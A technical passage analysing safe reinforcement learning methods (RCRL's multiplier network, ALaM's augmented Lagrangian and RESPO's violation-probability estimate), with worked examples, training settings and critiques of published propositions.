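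Bohez and colleagues justify the network by assuming that nearby states have similar multipliers. This is only partly true in the one-decision example. As $b$ falls from 2 to 0, the correct multiplier rises smoothly along $4 - 2b$. Just below $b = 0$, the state becomes infeasible and the multiplier jumps from 4 to its upper limit, which may be in the hundreds. A network tends to smooth out such a jump. If it outputs 20 at $b = 0.5$, where 3 is correct, the policy takes $a = 0$ instead of $a = 0.5$ and loses all of the available reward, 1.75. Zhang and colleagues report this kind of error in trained networks, which over-penalize safe states near hazards. They also report the opposite error. As the policy changes, it visits different states, and the network can lose penalties that are still needed elsewhere.

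RCRL's multiplier network ends in a softplus function, $\log(1 + e^x)$, so its output can approach zero but never reach it. Because RCRL uses a signed $h$, a positive multiplier rewards extra margin even at a feasible state. For example, a leftover multiplier of 1 at $b = 3$ lowers the action from 2 to 1.5, although 2 already satisfies the constraint. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues explain the method by saying that the size of the multiplier is irrelevant at a feasible state because the safety value there is 0, which is correct for the non-negative $h$ they use.

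Multiplier networks can also be used with other constraints. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attaches "neural multipliers" to a constraint on a safety index. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) does so for motion planning in autonomous driving and treats any multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite.

### A Lagrangian that doesn't need the feasible set

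With a multiplier for every feasible starting state, the Lagrangian of the RCRL problem is

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[-V^\pi(s)\,\mathbb 1_{s\in\mathcal S_f} + V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbb 1_{s\notin\mathcal S_f}\big] + \int_{\mathcal S_f\cap\mathcal S_0} \lambda(s)\,V_h^\pi(s)\,ds.$$

A learner can't evaluate this, because $\mathcal S_f$ appears three times and is exactly what nobody knows before training. Yu and colleagues replace it with a surrogate that needs only samples of starting states:

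$$\hat{\mathcal L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[-V^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\,V_h^\pi(s)\big].$$

The same formula now applies to every starting state, feasible or not, and the behavior of the multiplier separates the two cases. If some policy can make the safety value at $s$ non-positive, $\lambda(s)$ can settle at a finite value. If no policy can, $\lambda(s)$ keeps growing until the safety term outweighs the return, as the original problem requires in infeasible states.

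Replacing the integral with an expectation also rescales the multipliers. The original Lagrangian weights a state's return by $d_0(s)$ but not its constraint, so the multiplier must include that factor. If starting states with $b = 1$ have a density of 0.01, their original multiplier is 0.02. The surrogate weights both terms by the density, so their multiplier is 2 however rare they are. Ma and colleagues use this rescaling to justify their own sampled Lagrangian. The rescaling is valid because multiplying a constraint by a positive number doesn't change which policies satisfy it.

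The multipliers of infeasible states diverge, which would make the surrogate diverge too, so Yu and colleagues impose a large upper bound, $\lambda_{\max}$. They list no value for it among their hyperparameters, and softplus does not itself impose an upper bound.

In the one-decision example, any cap of 4 or more is harmless. A cap of 3 leaves the policy at $a = 0.5$ when $b = -1$, so the violation is half a unit larger than necessary. It also makes the policy violate a constraint it could have met. At $b = 0.25$ the correct multiplier is 3.5, so capping it at 3 makes the policy overshoot by 0.25.

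A finite cap is not always enough either. The threshold of 4 exists because the safety value rises linearly with $a$. If the safety value were $a^2 - b$ instead, small actions would barely raise it. In an infeasible state, the policy would choose $a = 2/(1+\lambda)$, which stays above 0 for any finite $\lambda$. A feasible state would need a multiplier of $2/\sqrt b - 1$, which is 19 at $b = 0.01$ and 199 at $b = 0.0001$. A state close to the edge of the feasible set can therefore have a very large multiplier and still be feasible.

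A very high cap is also a problem because the objective becomes huge in some states and stays small in others. Bohez and colleagues addressed this by dividing the objective by $1 + \lambda$, though they still restricted the multiplier to a fixed range. Dividing the surrogate the same way would give the return a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the safety value a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, both between 0 and 1.

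All of these cases assume a correct safety value, but in practice the multiplier depends on the critic's estimate of it. Where discounting makes an infeasible state appear feasible, the multiplier falls towards zero instead of rising to the cap.

### Does the surrogate solve the same problem?

Yu and colleagues claim in a proposition that, if the original problem and the surrogate each have a unique solution, the surrogate's policy tends to the original's as $\lambda_{\max} \to \infty$.

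The proof divides the expectation into feasible and infeasible starting states and solves a separate min-max problem for each group. For the feasible group, this is the ordinary Lagrangian form of maximizing return subject to the constraints. For the infeasible group, the safety value is always positive, so the maximization sets every multiplier to $\lambda_{\max}$. As $\lambda_{\max}$ grows, the return becomes negligible relative to the safety term. The two cases together form the RCRL problem.

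This argument requires separating the states inside $\mathcal S_f$ from those outside it. The maximization can be separated because each $\lambda(s)$ appears only in its own term. For the minimization, Yu and colleagues argue that the policy is "statewise", so its choices inside and outside $\mathcal S_f$ are independent. Even if the choices are independent, the values are still coupled, because $V^\pi(s)$ and $V_h^\pi(s)$ depend on every action along the trajectory from $s$, and trajectories from both groups can pass through the same state.

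A small example shows that this can go wrong. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are equally likely starting states and there is no discounting. $B$ violates the constraint with $h = 1$ and always leads to a safe state $U$. From $A$, which is safe, the controller can go to $U$ or to a safe dead end $W$. At $U$ it can stay safe and earn 1, or earn 10 by passing through another state with $h = 1$. Nothing else earns any reward.

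In the RCRL problem, the best policy goes from $A$ to $U$ and stays safe there, for a return of 1. $B$ has no say in the matter, since its return doesn't count and its safety value is 1 whatever happens at $U$. In the surrogate, $B$'s return does count. A second violation at $U$ costs $B$ nothing, because the safety value registers only the largest violation and $B$ has already incurred it. So compare two policies:

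- Go from $A$ to $U$ and stay safe. The surrogate equals $-\tfrac12(1 + 1) + \tfrac12\lambda_{\max}$.
- Go from $A$ to $W$, and take the 10 at $U$. The surrogate equals $-\tfrac12(0 + 10) + \tfrac12\lambda_{\max}$.

The second is lower by 4 for every value of the cap. Going from $A$ to $U$ and taking the 10 there is better still if the cap is below 10, but not if it is above 10. Both problems have unique solutions, and these differ however large $\lambda_{\max}$ becomes, so the proposition is false as stated.

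No episode in the example starts at $U$. If some did, taking the 10 would add a penalty of $d_0(U)\,\lambda_{\max}$, and a large enough cap would rule it out. Similarly, in any finite problem whose starting states include all of $\mathcal S_f$, a large enough cap forces the policy to be safe from every feasible state. Within $\mathcal S_f$, this leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem restricted to actions that lead to another feasible state. Such a problem has a single policy that is best from all of its states, so it doesn't matter whether a trajectory began in $\mathcal S_f$ or entered it later.

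RCRL's training loop also reduces the problem, because it updates the policy on states the controller has visited rather than on starting states alone. $U$ would appear in that data and receive its own multiplier. The algorithm Yu and colleagues run is better than the surrogate they analyse in this respect.

The assumption of uniqueness often fails for the original problem. For example, when the double integrator starts at rest at position 6, returning quickly and returning slowly have the same safety value, and the RCRL objective ignores the reward earned from that state, so the two policies tie. The surrogate sensibly breaks the tie in favor of the policy that earns more reward.

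Ma and colleagues rely on a similar exchange. They assume that a policy with unlimited fitting power can minimize the Lagrangian for each starting state separately. Fitting power would not help at $U$, where the policy has to choose one action for trajectories from both $A$ and $B$. From this exchange and convexity assumptions, they derive that state-by-state constraints allow at least as much return as a single averaged constraint. They also prove in the preceding theorem that, when all starting states are feasible, every policy that meets the constraint in each state also meets the average. Maximizing the same return over this smaller set of policies can't give a larger result, so the two theorems are compatible only if both kinds of constraint allow the same return.

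Shared trajectories also make the surrogate's multipliers ambiguous. Suppose that state $C$ always leads to state $D$, that only $D$ offers a choice (the earlier decision with $b = 1$), and that episodes are equally likely to start in either state. Without discounting, both states have the same return and the same safety value. The surrogate has the right solution, $a = 1$, whenever $\lambda(C) + \lambda(D) = 4$. The multipliers could be 2 and 2, or 4 and 0. In the second case, the zero multiplier suggests that the constraint at $D$ is slack, although it is binding. RCRL's policy update uses only the multiplier of the state where each action is taken, so training should bring $\lambda(D)$ to 2. It leaves $\lambda(C)$ undetermined because $C$ offers no choice for the multiplier to affect.

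One more consequence follows from the cap. For a fixed policy, the maximization sets $\lambda(s)$ to 0 where the safety value is negative and to $\lambda_{\max}$ where it is positive. The min-max problem is therefore the same as

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[-V^\pi(s) + \lambda_{\max}\max\{V_h^\pi(s),\,0\}\big],$$

a fixed penalty on violations, with one number for all states. So a single large number can enforce every constraint, provided that it multiplies only the violations and spare room in one state can't offset them in another. The case for a multiplier network is practical. With $b = 1$ and a fixed penalty of 100, the objective has a sharp corner at $a = 1$, where its slope jumps from −2 to 98, and a policy that learns by small steps will bounce around it. With a multiplier of 2 the objective is $a^2 - 2a - 2$, a smooth bowl with its lowest point at $a = 1$. Whether training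 actually finds such prices is a separate question.

### Why a solution has the largest feasible set

The other proposition is the basis for the claim that RCRL attains the largest feasible set. If the starting states include all of $\mathcal S_f$, then any policy $\pi$ that meets all the constraints of the RCRL problem satisfies $\mathcal S_f^\pi = \mathcal S_f$.

Every policy's feasible set lies inside $\mathcal S_f$, so it remains to show that $\mathcal S_f \subseteq \mathcal S_f^\pi$. By assumption, any state $s$ in $\mathcal S_f$ is a possible starting state, so the constraint applies to it and $V_h^\pi(s) \le 0$. By definition, $s$ is then in $\mathcal S_f^\pi$.

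This argument follows from the definitions alone and does not use the reward, the multipliers or the learning algorithm. Its conclusion, that the policy is safe wherever safety is possible, is also its assumption. The remaining work is to cover the set and find such a policy.

In a finite problem, a single policy can be safe from every feasible state. The definition of $\mathcal S_f$ requires only that each feasible state have some safe policy, which could differ from state to state. But from every feasible state, at least one action leads to a feasible state, namely the first action of whichever policy keeps it safe. A policy that picks such an action in every feasible state never leaves the set.

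Covering $\mathcal S_f$ with starting states is difficult. Yu and colleagues suggest drawing them uniformly from the safe set, which contains $\mathcal S_f$, but on the double integrator about 58 percent of those states would be infeasible. The multipliers at these infeasible states all rise toward the cap, so states that no policy can keep safe would supply most of the objective's magnitude. This wouldn't matter if the policy could choose the action at each state separately, but a neural network shares its weights between states, so a large term at an infeasible state can change the action at a feasible one nearby.

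In the drone task, the starting states don't cover the feasible set. Yu and colleagues draw the height from 0.25 to 1.75, so a third of the episodes begin outside the permitted corridor. They draw the horizontal position from −1.5 to 1.5, but the constraint concerns only height, so a drone hovering at a horizontal position of 1.8 and a height of 1 can stay safe forever. That state is feasible, but no episode starts there. The gap is probably harmless, since moving sideways hardly changes the problem of staying at the right height, but strictly the proposition doesn't apply to this experiment. A policy that meets the constraints would guarantee safety only from the feasible starting states that the distribution includes and from every state on the trajectories that follow.

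The desired policy must satisfy the constraint at every feasible state. A policy breaks the constraint at exactly the states in $\mathcal S_f$ that it fails to keep safe, and these can far outnumber the states where it takes a wrong action. If many trajectories pass through one narrow gap and the policy steers wrongly there, every state whose trajectory leads through the gap is outside the policy's feasible set, even if the policy acts correctly everywhere else.

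## Training the critics, the policy and the multiplier network

To find the saddle point of the surrogate Lagrangian, RCRL uses four neural networks: a reward critic $Q_\omega(s,a)$, a safety critic $Q_h(s,a;\phi)$, a policy $\pi_\theta(s)$ and the multiplier network $\lambda_\xi(s)$. The critics take both a state and an action because the policy update depends on how a small change in the action would affect reward and safety. For the policy's own action, the safety critic estimates the safety value, $Q_h(s,\pi(s)) = V_h^\pi(s)$.

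### One iteration

Every step in the environment adds a transition to a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Each transition holds the state, action, reward, value of $h$ and next state. The updates use random batches from this buffer.

The reward critic moves towards the usual one-step target, and the safety critic towards the discounted self-consistency target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_\omega(s', \pi_\theta(s')), \qquad y_h = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\ Q_h(s', \pi_\theta(s'))\}.$$

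Training minimizes half the squared difference between each critic's estimate and its target. The next action in the target comes from the current policy, so transitions collected under older policies can still train critics for the current one.

The policy then descends the loss

$$J_\pi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\big[-Q_\omega(s,\pi_\theta(s)) + \lambda_\xi(s)\,Q_h(s,\pi_\theta(s))\big],$$

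where $\mathcal D$ is the buffer. By the chain rule, its gradient at one state is

$$\nabla_a\big[-Q_\omega(s,a) + \lambda_\xi(s)\,Q_h(s,a)\big]\Big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\ \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s).$$

The bracket gives the direction in which the action should move, and $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ translates this into changes of the weights. Only the slope of the safety critic matters here. Its value matters in the last update, gradient ascent on the multiplier network:

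$$\xi \leftarrow \xi + \beta_3\, Q_h(s,\pi_\theta(s))\,\nabla_\xi \lambda_\xi(s).$$

A positive safety value raises the multiplier at that state and a negative one lowers it.

In the earlier one-decision problem with $b = 1$, the reward value is $4a - a^2$ and the safety value is $a - 1$. If the policy chooses $a = 1.5$ and the multiplier is 0.5, the slope of the loss is $-(4-3) + 0.5 = -0.5$, so the policy increases $a$ and moves further past the limit. The safety value is 0.5, so the multiplier rises. The policy starts to decrease $a$ only once the multiplier exceeds $4 - 2a$.

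Yu and colleagues build this version on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. They call the result Reachable Actor Critic.

### The on-policy version

The version used for the navigation tasks, called Reachable Constrained Optimization, is based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects fresh episodes with the current policy, updates on them and discards them. This version fits the safety value to whole episodes instead of a one-step target.

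Yu and colleagues write the target for each step, the cost-to-go, as $\hat H_t = \max_t h_t$ without giving the range of the maximum. Taking the largest value from each step onwards matches the definition of the safety value. If $h$ takes the values −3, 1, −2 and −4, this gives targets of 1, 1, −2 and −4. A running maximum from the start of the episode would give −3, 1, 1 and 1, which wrongly labels the state just before the violation safe and the two states after it unsafe. An implementation should therefore compute the maximum backwards from the end of the episode.

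PPO updates the policy with advantages, which measure how much an action raises a value compared with the policy's average action. Let $\rho$ be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. For the reward advantage $A$, the clipped version is

$$\bar A = \min\{\rho A,\ g(\epsilon, A)\}, \qquad g(\epsilon, A) = \begin{cases}(1+\epsilon)A & A \ge 0\\ (1-\epsilon)A & A < 0,\end{cases}$$

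with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Once a good action has become 20 percent more likely, the gradient vanishes, so one batch cannot drag the policy far from the data. With the signs of the off-policy loss, the policy minimizes $-\bar A + \lambda_\xi(s)\bar A_h$, and the multiplier network maximizes it.

Yu and colleagues say only that the safety advantage $\bar A_h$ "has a similar computation". Copying the formula unchanged would remove the clip's limit on the policy update, because the policy minimizes this term. For an action with $A_h = 1$, the expression $\min\{\rho, 1.2\}$ keeps falling until $\rho = 0$. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives $\max\{\rho, 0.8\}$, which stops falling at 0.8 as intended.

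Each batch contains 8,000 steps, or eight full episodes. The critics and the policy share a learning rate that falls from $3\times10^{-4}$ to 0, while the multiplier network's learning rate starts at $10^{-4}$.

### Learning rates and why they differ

The off-policy settings separate the components much more widely. All networks have two hidden layers of 256 units, and each batch contains 512 transitions.

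| Component | Learning rate, start to end | Steps between updates | Rate per step, start | Rate per step, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Policy | $2\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 4 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Multiplier network | $6\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 12 | $5\times10^{-8}$ | $8.3\times10^{-9}$ |

The Adam optimizer rescales gradients so that a weight typically moves by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. The last two columns are therefore a fair guide to relative speed: 2,000 to 100 to 1 at the start, and 120 to 30 to 1 at the end. (The convergence theorem needs these gaps to widen without limit, but here they narrow.)

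The critics go fastest because the policy follows their slopes, which are useful only if they describe the current policy. The multiplier goes slowest because the violations it responds to should reflect the current price. In the one-decision problem one can work out what happens otherwise. Let the action follow its gradient at rate $p$ and the multiplier at rate $m$. Near the solution, the violation $x = a - 1$ obeys

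$$\ddot x + 2p\,\dot x + pm\,x = 0,$$

which is the equation of a damped spring. It oscillates when $m > p$ and settles without oscillating otherwise. The damping comes from the curvature of the reward. If reward rose in a straight line, the middle term would vanish, and the action and the multiplier would chase each other forever at any ratio of rates. A slow multiplier has a cost too: with $m$ far below $p$, the violation shrinks at a rate of only about $m/2$.

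The 2021 method separated the learning speeds of the policy and multiplier much less than RCRL does. Ma and colleagues used the same update intervals of 4 and 12 in their obstacle tasks, taking the idea of delayed updates from adversarial training and earlier actor-critic work. But their multiplier rate fell from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, while the policy's fell from $3\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$. RCRL's starting rate for the multiplier is about 80 times lower than theirs. With the update intervals taken into account, their multiplier network learned more slowly per step than the policy at the start and faster by the end. They also postponed training it until the cost value came close to its limit. They report that these measures helped a great deal, but still list oscillation among the method's weaknesses.

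It is also 500 times lower than the $3\times10^{-4}$ that Yu and colleagues use for the single multiplier in their SAC baseline. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because each update of the network changes roughly 69,000 weights, and the effects of those changes on the output can add up.

The softplus output changes the speed again. Its slope at output $\lambda$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, which enters once when the gradient passes back through it and once more when the changed input produces a new output. A plain gradient step thus changes the multiplier by an amount proportional to

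$$Q_h\,(1 - e^{-\lambda})^2.$$

The squared factor is 0.75 at $\lambda = 2$ but about 0.0001 at $\lambda = 0.01$, so a multiplier that has dropped almost to zero will barely increase when its state becomes dangerous. Adam compensates only partly, because it rescales updates separately for each weight, not for each state.

Yu and colleagues also clip gradients, which keeps one extreme batch from ruining a network. They present clipping as the practical counterpart of the projection in their theory, which keeps the weights inside a bounded set. But clipping only limits the length of each step, and many short steps in one direction can still move the weights arbitrarily far.

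### Which states the training covers

Each drone episode starts from a random state, with every variable drawn uniformly:

| Variable | Range |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Horizontal speed | −1.0 to 1.0 |
| Height | 0.25 to 1.75 |
| Vertical speed | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Pitch angle | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Pitch rate | −0.1 to 0.1 |

The speeds matter as much as the positions. The motors can only push upwards, so only gravity can slow a level drone's climb. If the units are metres and seconds, stopping from 1.5 metres per second takes at least 0.11 metres, so a drone that starts 0.1 metres below the ceiling at that speed will break through it. If every episode began at a hover, a reasonably good policy would rarely enter such states, and the safety critic would have little data for estimating where the feasible set ends.

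Even so, the starting states cover only a small part of the state space. A state has 12 numbers, six for the drone and six for the next waypoint on the circle it has to follow. Yu and colleagues start each episode with the waypoint nearest to the drone, or with a random one if the drone is at the exact centre. No episode therefore begins with the waypoint on the far side of the circle from the drone, although the policy's action depends on the waypoint's position.

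The derivation averages over these starting states, while the training loss averages over the replay buffer. Only the first of the 360 states in a full drone episode is a starting state. Constraining the later states too is mostly an advantage, but the loss weights each state by how often recent policies visited it. The buffer holds 50,000 transitions, about 139 full episodes, whereas Ma and colleagues kept 500,000. As the policy improves, uneventful flight gradually replaces the early crashes from which the networks learned which states are dangerous.

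### How training goes wrong

The loss is an unreliable sign of training problems because the policy network minimizes it while the multiplier network maximizes it. Plotting returns, constraint violations and multipliers together is more useful.

When multipliers oscillate, returns and violations rise and fall together, and the multipliers lag behind them. Several remedies treat the multiplier update as a feedback controller. PID methods, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers, add terms that respond to the current violation and its trend. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates and cancels disturbances, and its update rule includes the PID and ordinary updates as special cases. These controllers adjust a single number, so they don't address what happens when neighbouring states share a network.

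Multipliers can also rise everywhere. Violations then drop to nearly zero and returns collapse, because the safety term outweighs the reward and the agent stops moving or retreats. Infeasible starting states are a likely cause, because the network spreads their high multipliers to nearby states. The easiest check is to look at obviously safe states, such as a drone hovering in mid-corridor, where multipliers should be near zero.

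When a safety critic lags behind the policy, violations rise while multipliers fall, because the critic still describes an earlier, safer policy and the multiplier network lowers the multipliers in response. Yu and colleagues don't report seeing this, but their fast critic updates guard against it. One-step targets carry information about a violation back through a trajectory one step at a time. In a table of values, a violation 50 steps ahead would need at least 50 rounds of updates to affect the present state's value, and the policy would have changed 12 times by then. Comparing the critic's prediction with the largest $h$ in a fresh episode reveals the lag.

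States that are rarely in the buffer may never be constrained, even when the training curves look perfect, because the network only extrapolates their multipliers. The only way to test states outside the buffer is to start episodes in them. Averages also hide violations among states that are in the buffer. Ma and colleagues plotted the cost values of a whole batch of states and found that, with a single multiplier, the average met the limit while about half of the states exceeded it.

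Some violations early in training are normal. Yu and colleagues observe more of them with RCRL than with more conservative methods, and explain that RCRL explores the boundary of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it. Slow multiplier updates probably contribute too, because the multipliers take time to reach a useful level. Violations that keep returning, rather than fading as the multipliers settle, suggest oscillation or forgetting.

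### An augmented Lagrangian for the multiplier network

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy for multiplier networks, the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM). They attribute the problem to the multiplier's delayed response, overshoots that the network spreads between neighbouring states, and gradient ascent on the weights. The theory requires the multiplier at each state $s$ to change by $\alpha F(s)$, where $F$ is the constrained quantity. Gradient ascent on the weights produces a different change, distorted by the derivatives of the network's output with respect to those weights. The softplus factor above is a small example of this distortion.

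ALaM first adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. For each state, the term $\lambda F$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\max\{0,\ \lambda + \rho F\}^2 - \lambda^2\Big),$$

where $\rho$ now denotes the penalty factor. Its slope with respect to $F$ is $\max\{0, \lambda + \rho F\}$, and this is the price that the policy actually faces. The price rises as soon as $F$ does, without waiting for the multiplier. After the policy update, the multiplier moves to that same price:

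$$\lambda_{\text{target}} = \max\{0,\ \lambda + \rho F\}.$$

Comparing ordinary updates with step size 5 to augmented ones with $\rho = 5$ on the one-decision problem with $b = 1$ shows the benefit. Both start from $\lambda = 0$, and the policy minimizes its loss completely in every round.

| Round | $\lambda$, ordinary | $a$, ordinary | $\lambda$, augmented | $a$, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
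| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.01 |

The ordinary version alternates forever between an unsafe action and one that earns no reward. The augmented version approaches the correct solution, $\lambda = 2$ and $a = 1$. With a step size of 2, the ordinary version would have reached it in one update, but the ideal step size depends on the curvature at each state, which nobody knows beforehand.

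The penalty also fixes a flaw in the plain Lagrangian, where a leftover multiplier of 1 at $b = 3$ unnecessarily lowered the action from 2 to 1.5. With $\rho = 5$, the effective multiplier at $a = 2$ is $\max\{0, 1 - 5\} = 0$, so the action stays at 2.

The other change is to train the network by regression towards $\lambda_{\text{target}}$, holding the target constant while differentiating. At the current weights, the gradient of the squared error is $-2\rho F\,\nabla\lambda$ wherever the target is above zero, so the first regression step there has the same direction as ordinary gradient ascent. The two methods can differ only because of the cut-off at zero and because later regression steps move towards a target that stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues take five small regression steps every 200 policy steps. In their ablation, replacing regression with gradient ascent made training oscillate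 more, so the difference appears to matter in practice.

They prove that the multipliers converge weakly to an optimal solution of the dual problem and that any weak limit of the policies is globally optimal. Weak convergence concerns averages over states, so the multiplier at a particular state may keep fluctuating. The proof assumes that return is concave and $F$ convex in the policy, that each policy update finds the exact minimum, and that the network fits its target exactly. It also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists, so the starting states cannot include an infeasible region. They acknowledge that their argument needs the convexity assumption and that the usual reformulation does not easily remove it.

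The framework allows $F$ to be a reachability value, but the tested algorithm, SAC-ALaM, limits a cumulative cost, the discounted sum of 0/1 violation indicators, to 0.1. With a discount of 0.99, a state meets that limit if its only violation lasts one step and is at least 230 steps away, or if there is a 10 percent chance of a one-step violation now. The cumulative cost is never negative, so multipliers can fall only if the limit is above zero. With a limit of 0.1 and $\rho$ at its maximum of 5, a multiplier's target can fall by at most 0.5 per update, while a high cumulative cost can raise it by hundreds. A signed safety value would let the multipliers fall much faster in comfortably safe states.

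The experiments cover eight tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with five random seeds and 4 million environment steps for each. The simulated robots range from a point and a car to a four-legged ant, and must reach goals, press buttons, circle an area or run below a speed limit. SAC-ALaM outperformed seven other algorithms on the combination of return and cost. SAC with a single multiplier and SAC with Ma and colleagues' multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control and an earlier augmented method reduced the oscillation but often lost return. Zhang and colleagues present these results as plots, and their overall comparison rescales each task so that the best result becomes 1 and the worst 0, which shows the ranking but not how large the gaps were.

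Maps of the learned multipliers show that as the robot's speed increases, SAC-ALaM's multipliers rise around the obstacles, because braking takes longer, and fall inside them, because a fast robot leaves sooner and accumulates less cost. The older multiplier network assigns high multipliers almost everywhere at high speed. The drop inside the obstacles is specific to a cumulative cost, because a safety value records the deepest violation, however briefly it lasts. The experiments didn't include RCRL as a baseline, so they don't show whether ALaM would stabilize multipliers attached to a safety value.

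## Estimating the probability of violation: the RESPO method

RESPO drops the multiplier network and returns to a single multiplier for all states. It also learns the probability of a future violation, which determines how much reward counts in each state. Ganai and colleagues justify this design with three criticisms of RCRL: it assumes deterministic dynamics, its maximum gives a weak training signal, and it is not guaranteed to bring a policy back to the feasible set from outside.

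### What the maximum leaves out

A trajectory with violation losses 3, 0, 0, … has the same safety value as one with losses 3, 3, 3, …, because the largest loss is 3 in both. The fast and slow returns from position 6 on the double integrator tied for the same reason. The discounted sums of the two loss sequences differ, at 3 and 300 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Training on later states of the second trajectory doesn't help, because the same tie between 3, 0, 0, … and 3, 3, 3, … recurs at each of them. More generally, an improvement that leaves the largest loss unchanged also leaves the safety value unchanged at every state before that loss occurs.

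Sometimes the maximum favors staying in violation. Suppose a robot stands in a hazard where the loss is 1, and the only way out passes through two steps with a loss of 3. Leaving has a safety value of 3 and staying has a safety value of 1, so RCRL's criterion keeps the robot where it is. The discounted sum of future losses favors leaving, since it is about 6 for leaving and 100 for staying. The better choice depends on what the loss measures. If it measures how hard a gripper presses on someone's hand, pressing lightly for a long time may well be better than briefly crushing the hand.

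Ganai and colleagues illustrate this criticism on the double integrator. They start both methods from states that are safe but infeasible, and only RESPO's policy returns to the feasible set. However, their 0/1 loss puts RCRL at a disadvantage. It makes the safety value 1 at every infeasible state under any policy, so RCRL cannot lower it there. With the original signed $h$, full braking from position 2 and speed 2 gives a safety value of 1, while half-strength braking gives 5. RCRL would therefore favor hard braking, but it would still not favor returning to the feasible set afterwards.

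### The probability of a violation

The traditional treatment of uncertainty in reachability is to plan against the worst disturbance, which Ganai and colleagues describe in their survey as often too conservative. RESPO uses probabilities instead. Its reachability estimation function (REF) is

$$\phi^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\ge 0}\ \mathbb 1_{h(s_t) > 0}\Big], \qquad \text{starting from } s \text{ and following } \pi.$$

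From here on, $h$ is the violation loss, which is never negative. On a single trajectory, the maximum is 1 if a violation ever occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average over trajectories is the probability of a violation. The earlier state with a one-in-ten chance of permanent failure has an REF of 0.1, even though it counted as feasible under averaged safety values.

To get a recursion, separate the first state from the rest, as with the safety value:

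$$\phi^\pi(s) = \max\big\{\mathbb 1_{h(s)>0},\ \mathbb{E}[\phi^\pi(s')]\big\}.$$

Unlike with signed values, the expectation can be inside or outside the maximum here without changing the result. If $s$ violates the constraint, both versions equal 1. Otherwise, the indicator is 0 and the maximum returns the other term, which is never negative. A learner can therefore take the maximum at each sampled next state and average the results without introducing bias.

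The recursion still has an unwanted solution, $\phi = 1$ at every state. RESPO removes it with a discount and trains a network $p$ towards

$$p(s) = \max\big\{\mathbb 1_{h(s)>0},\ \gamma\, p(s')\big\}.$$

If $T$ is the number of steps until the first violation, the solution is $p(s) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, where trajectories without a violation contribute 0. This value depends on both how likely a violation is and how soon it comes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation that has probability 0.2 and lies ten steps ahead gives $0.2 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.18, and so does a certain violation about 170 steps away. But $p$ is zero only where the true probability of violation is zero, so discounting never makes an infeasible state exactly feasible.

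The objective depends on $\phi^*$, the REF of a safest policy. Ganai and colleagues call a policy safest if it has the lowest cost value, which is the expected discounted sum of violation losses. Under random dynamics, such a policy may not have the lowest probability of violation. Suppose one action leads to a loss of 0.1 with probability 0.5 and another leads to a loss of 10 with probability 0.1. The expected losses are 0.05 and 1, so the safest policy takes the first action and $\phi^* = 0.5$, although the second action has a violation probability of only 0.1. If two policies share the lowest cost value, $\phi^*$ may not be unique. Neither difficulty arises in a deterministic problem, because $\phi^*$ is 0 inside the largest feasible set and 1 outside it.

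### The objective

For deterministic dynamics, RESPO solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[V^\pi(s)\,(1-\phi^*(s)) - V_c^\pi(s)\,\phi^*(s)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi(s) = 0 \ \text{ for all } s \in \mathcal S_f\cap\mathcal S_0.$$

This is the RCRL problem with the cost value $V_c^\pi$ in place of the safety value. Constrained Markov decision processes also use a cumulative cost, which they keep within a budget. Here it can enforce a hard constraint because, by the first of two propositions, the cost value at a state is zero exactly when the policy is persistently safe from there. This holds because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, and the average of a non-negative quantity is zero only if the quantity is zero with probability 1. It would fail with a signed $h$, since a long stretch well within the safe region could cancel out a later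 collision. Zhang and colleagues rely on the same equivalence for the 0/1 costs in their multiplier method.

For random dynamics, Ganai and colleagues keep the objective and require $V_c^\pi(s) = 0$ "with probability $1-\phi^*(s)$". It is hard to take this literally. The cost value at a state is one number, which is either zero or not, and wherever $\phi^*(s)$ is positive, even the safest policy has a positive cost value. The function that the algorithm is built on is clearer:

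$$\min_\pi\max_\lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[\big(-V^\pi(s) + \lambda V_c^\pi(s)\big)(1-p(s)) + V_c^\pi(s)\,p(s)\big].$$

Reward has weight $1-p$ and cost has weight $\lambda(1-p) + p$. Dividing both by $1-p$ gives the price of cost relative to reward, an effective multiplier of

$$\lambda + \frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)}.$$

With $\lambda = 2$, it behaves as follows.

| $p$ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Effective multiplier |
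|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
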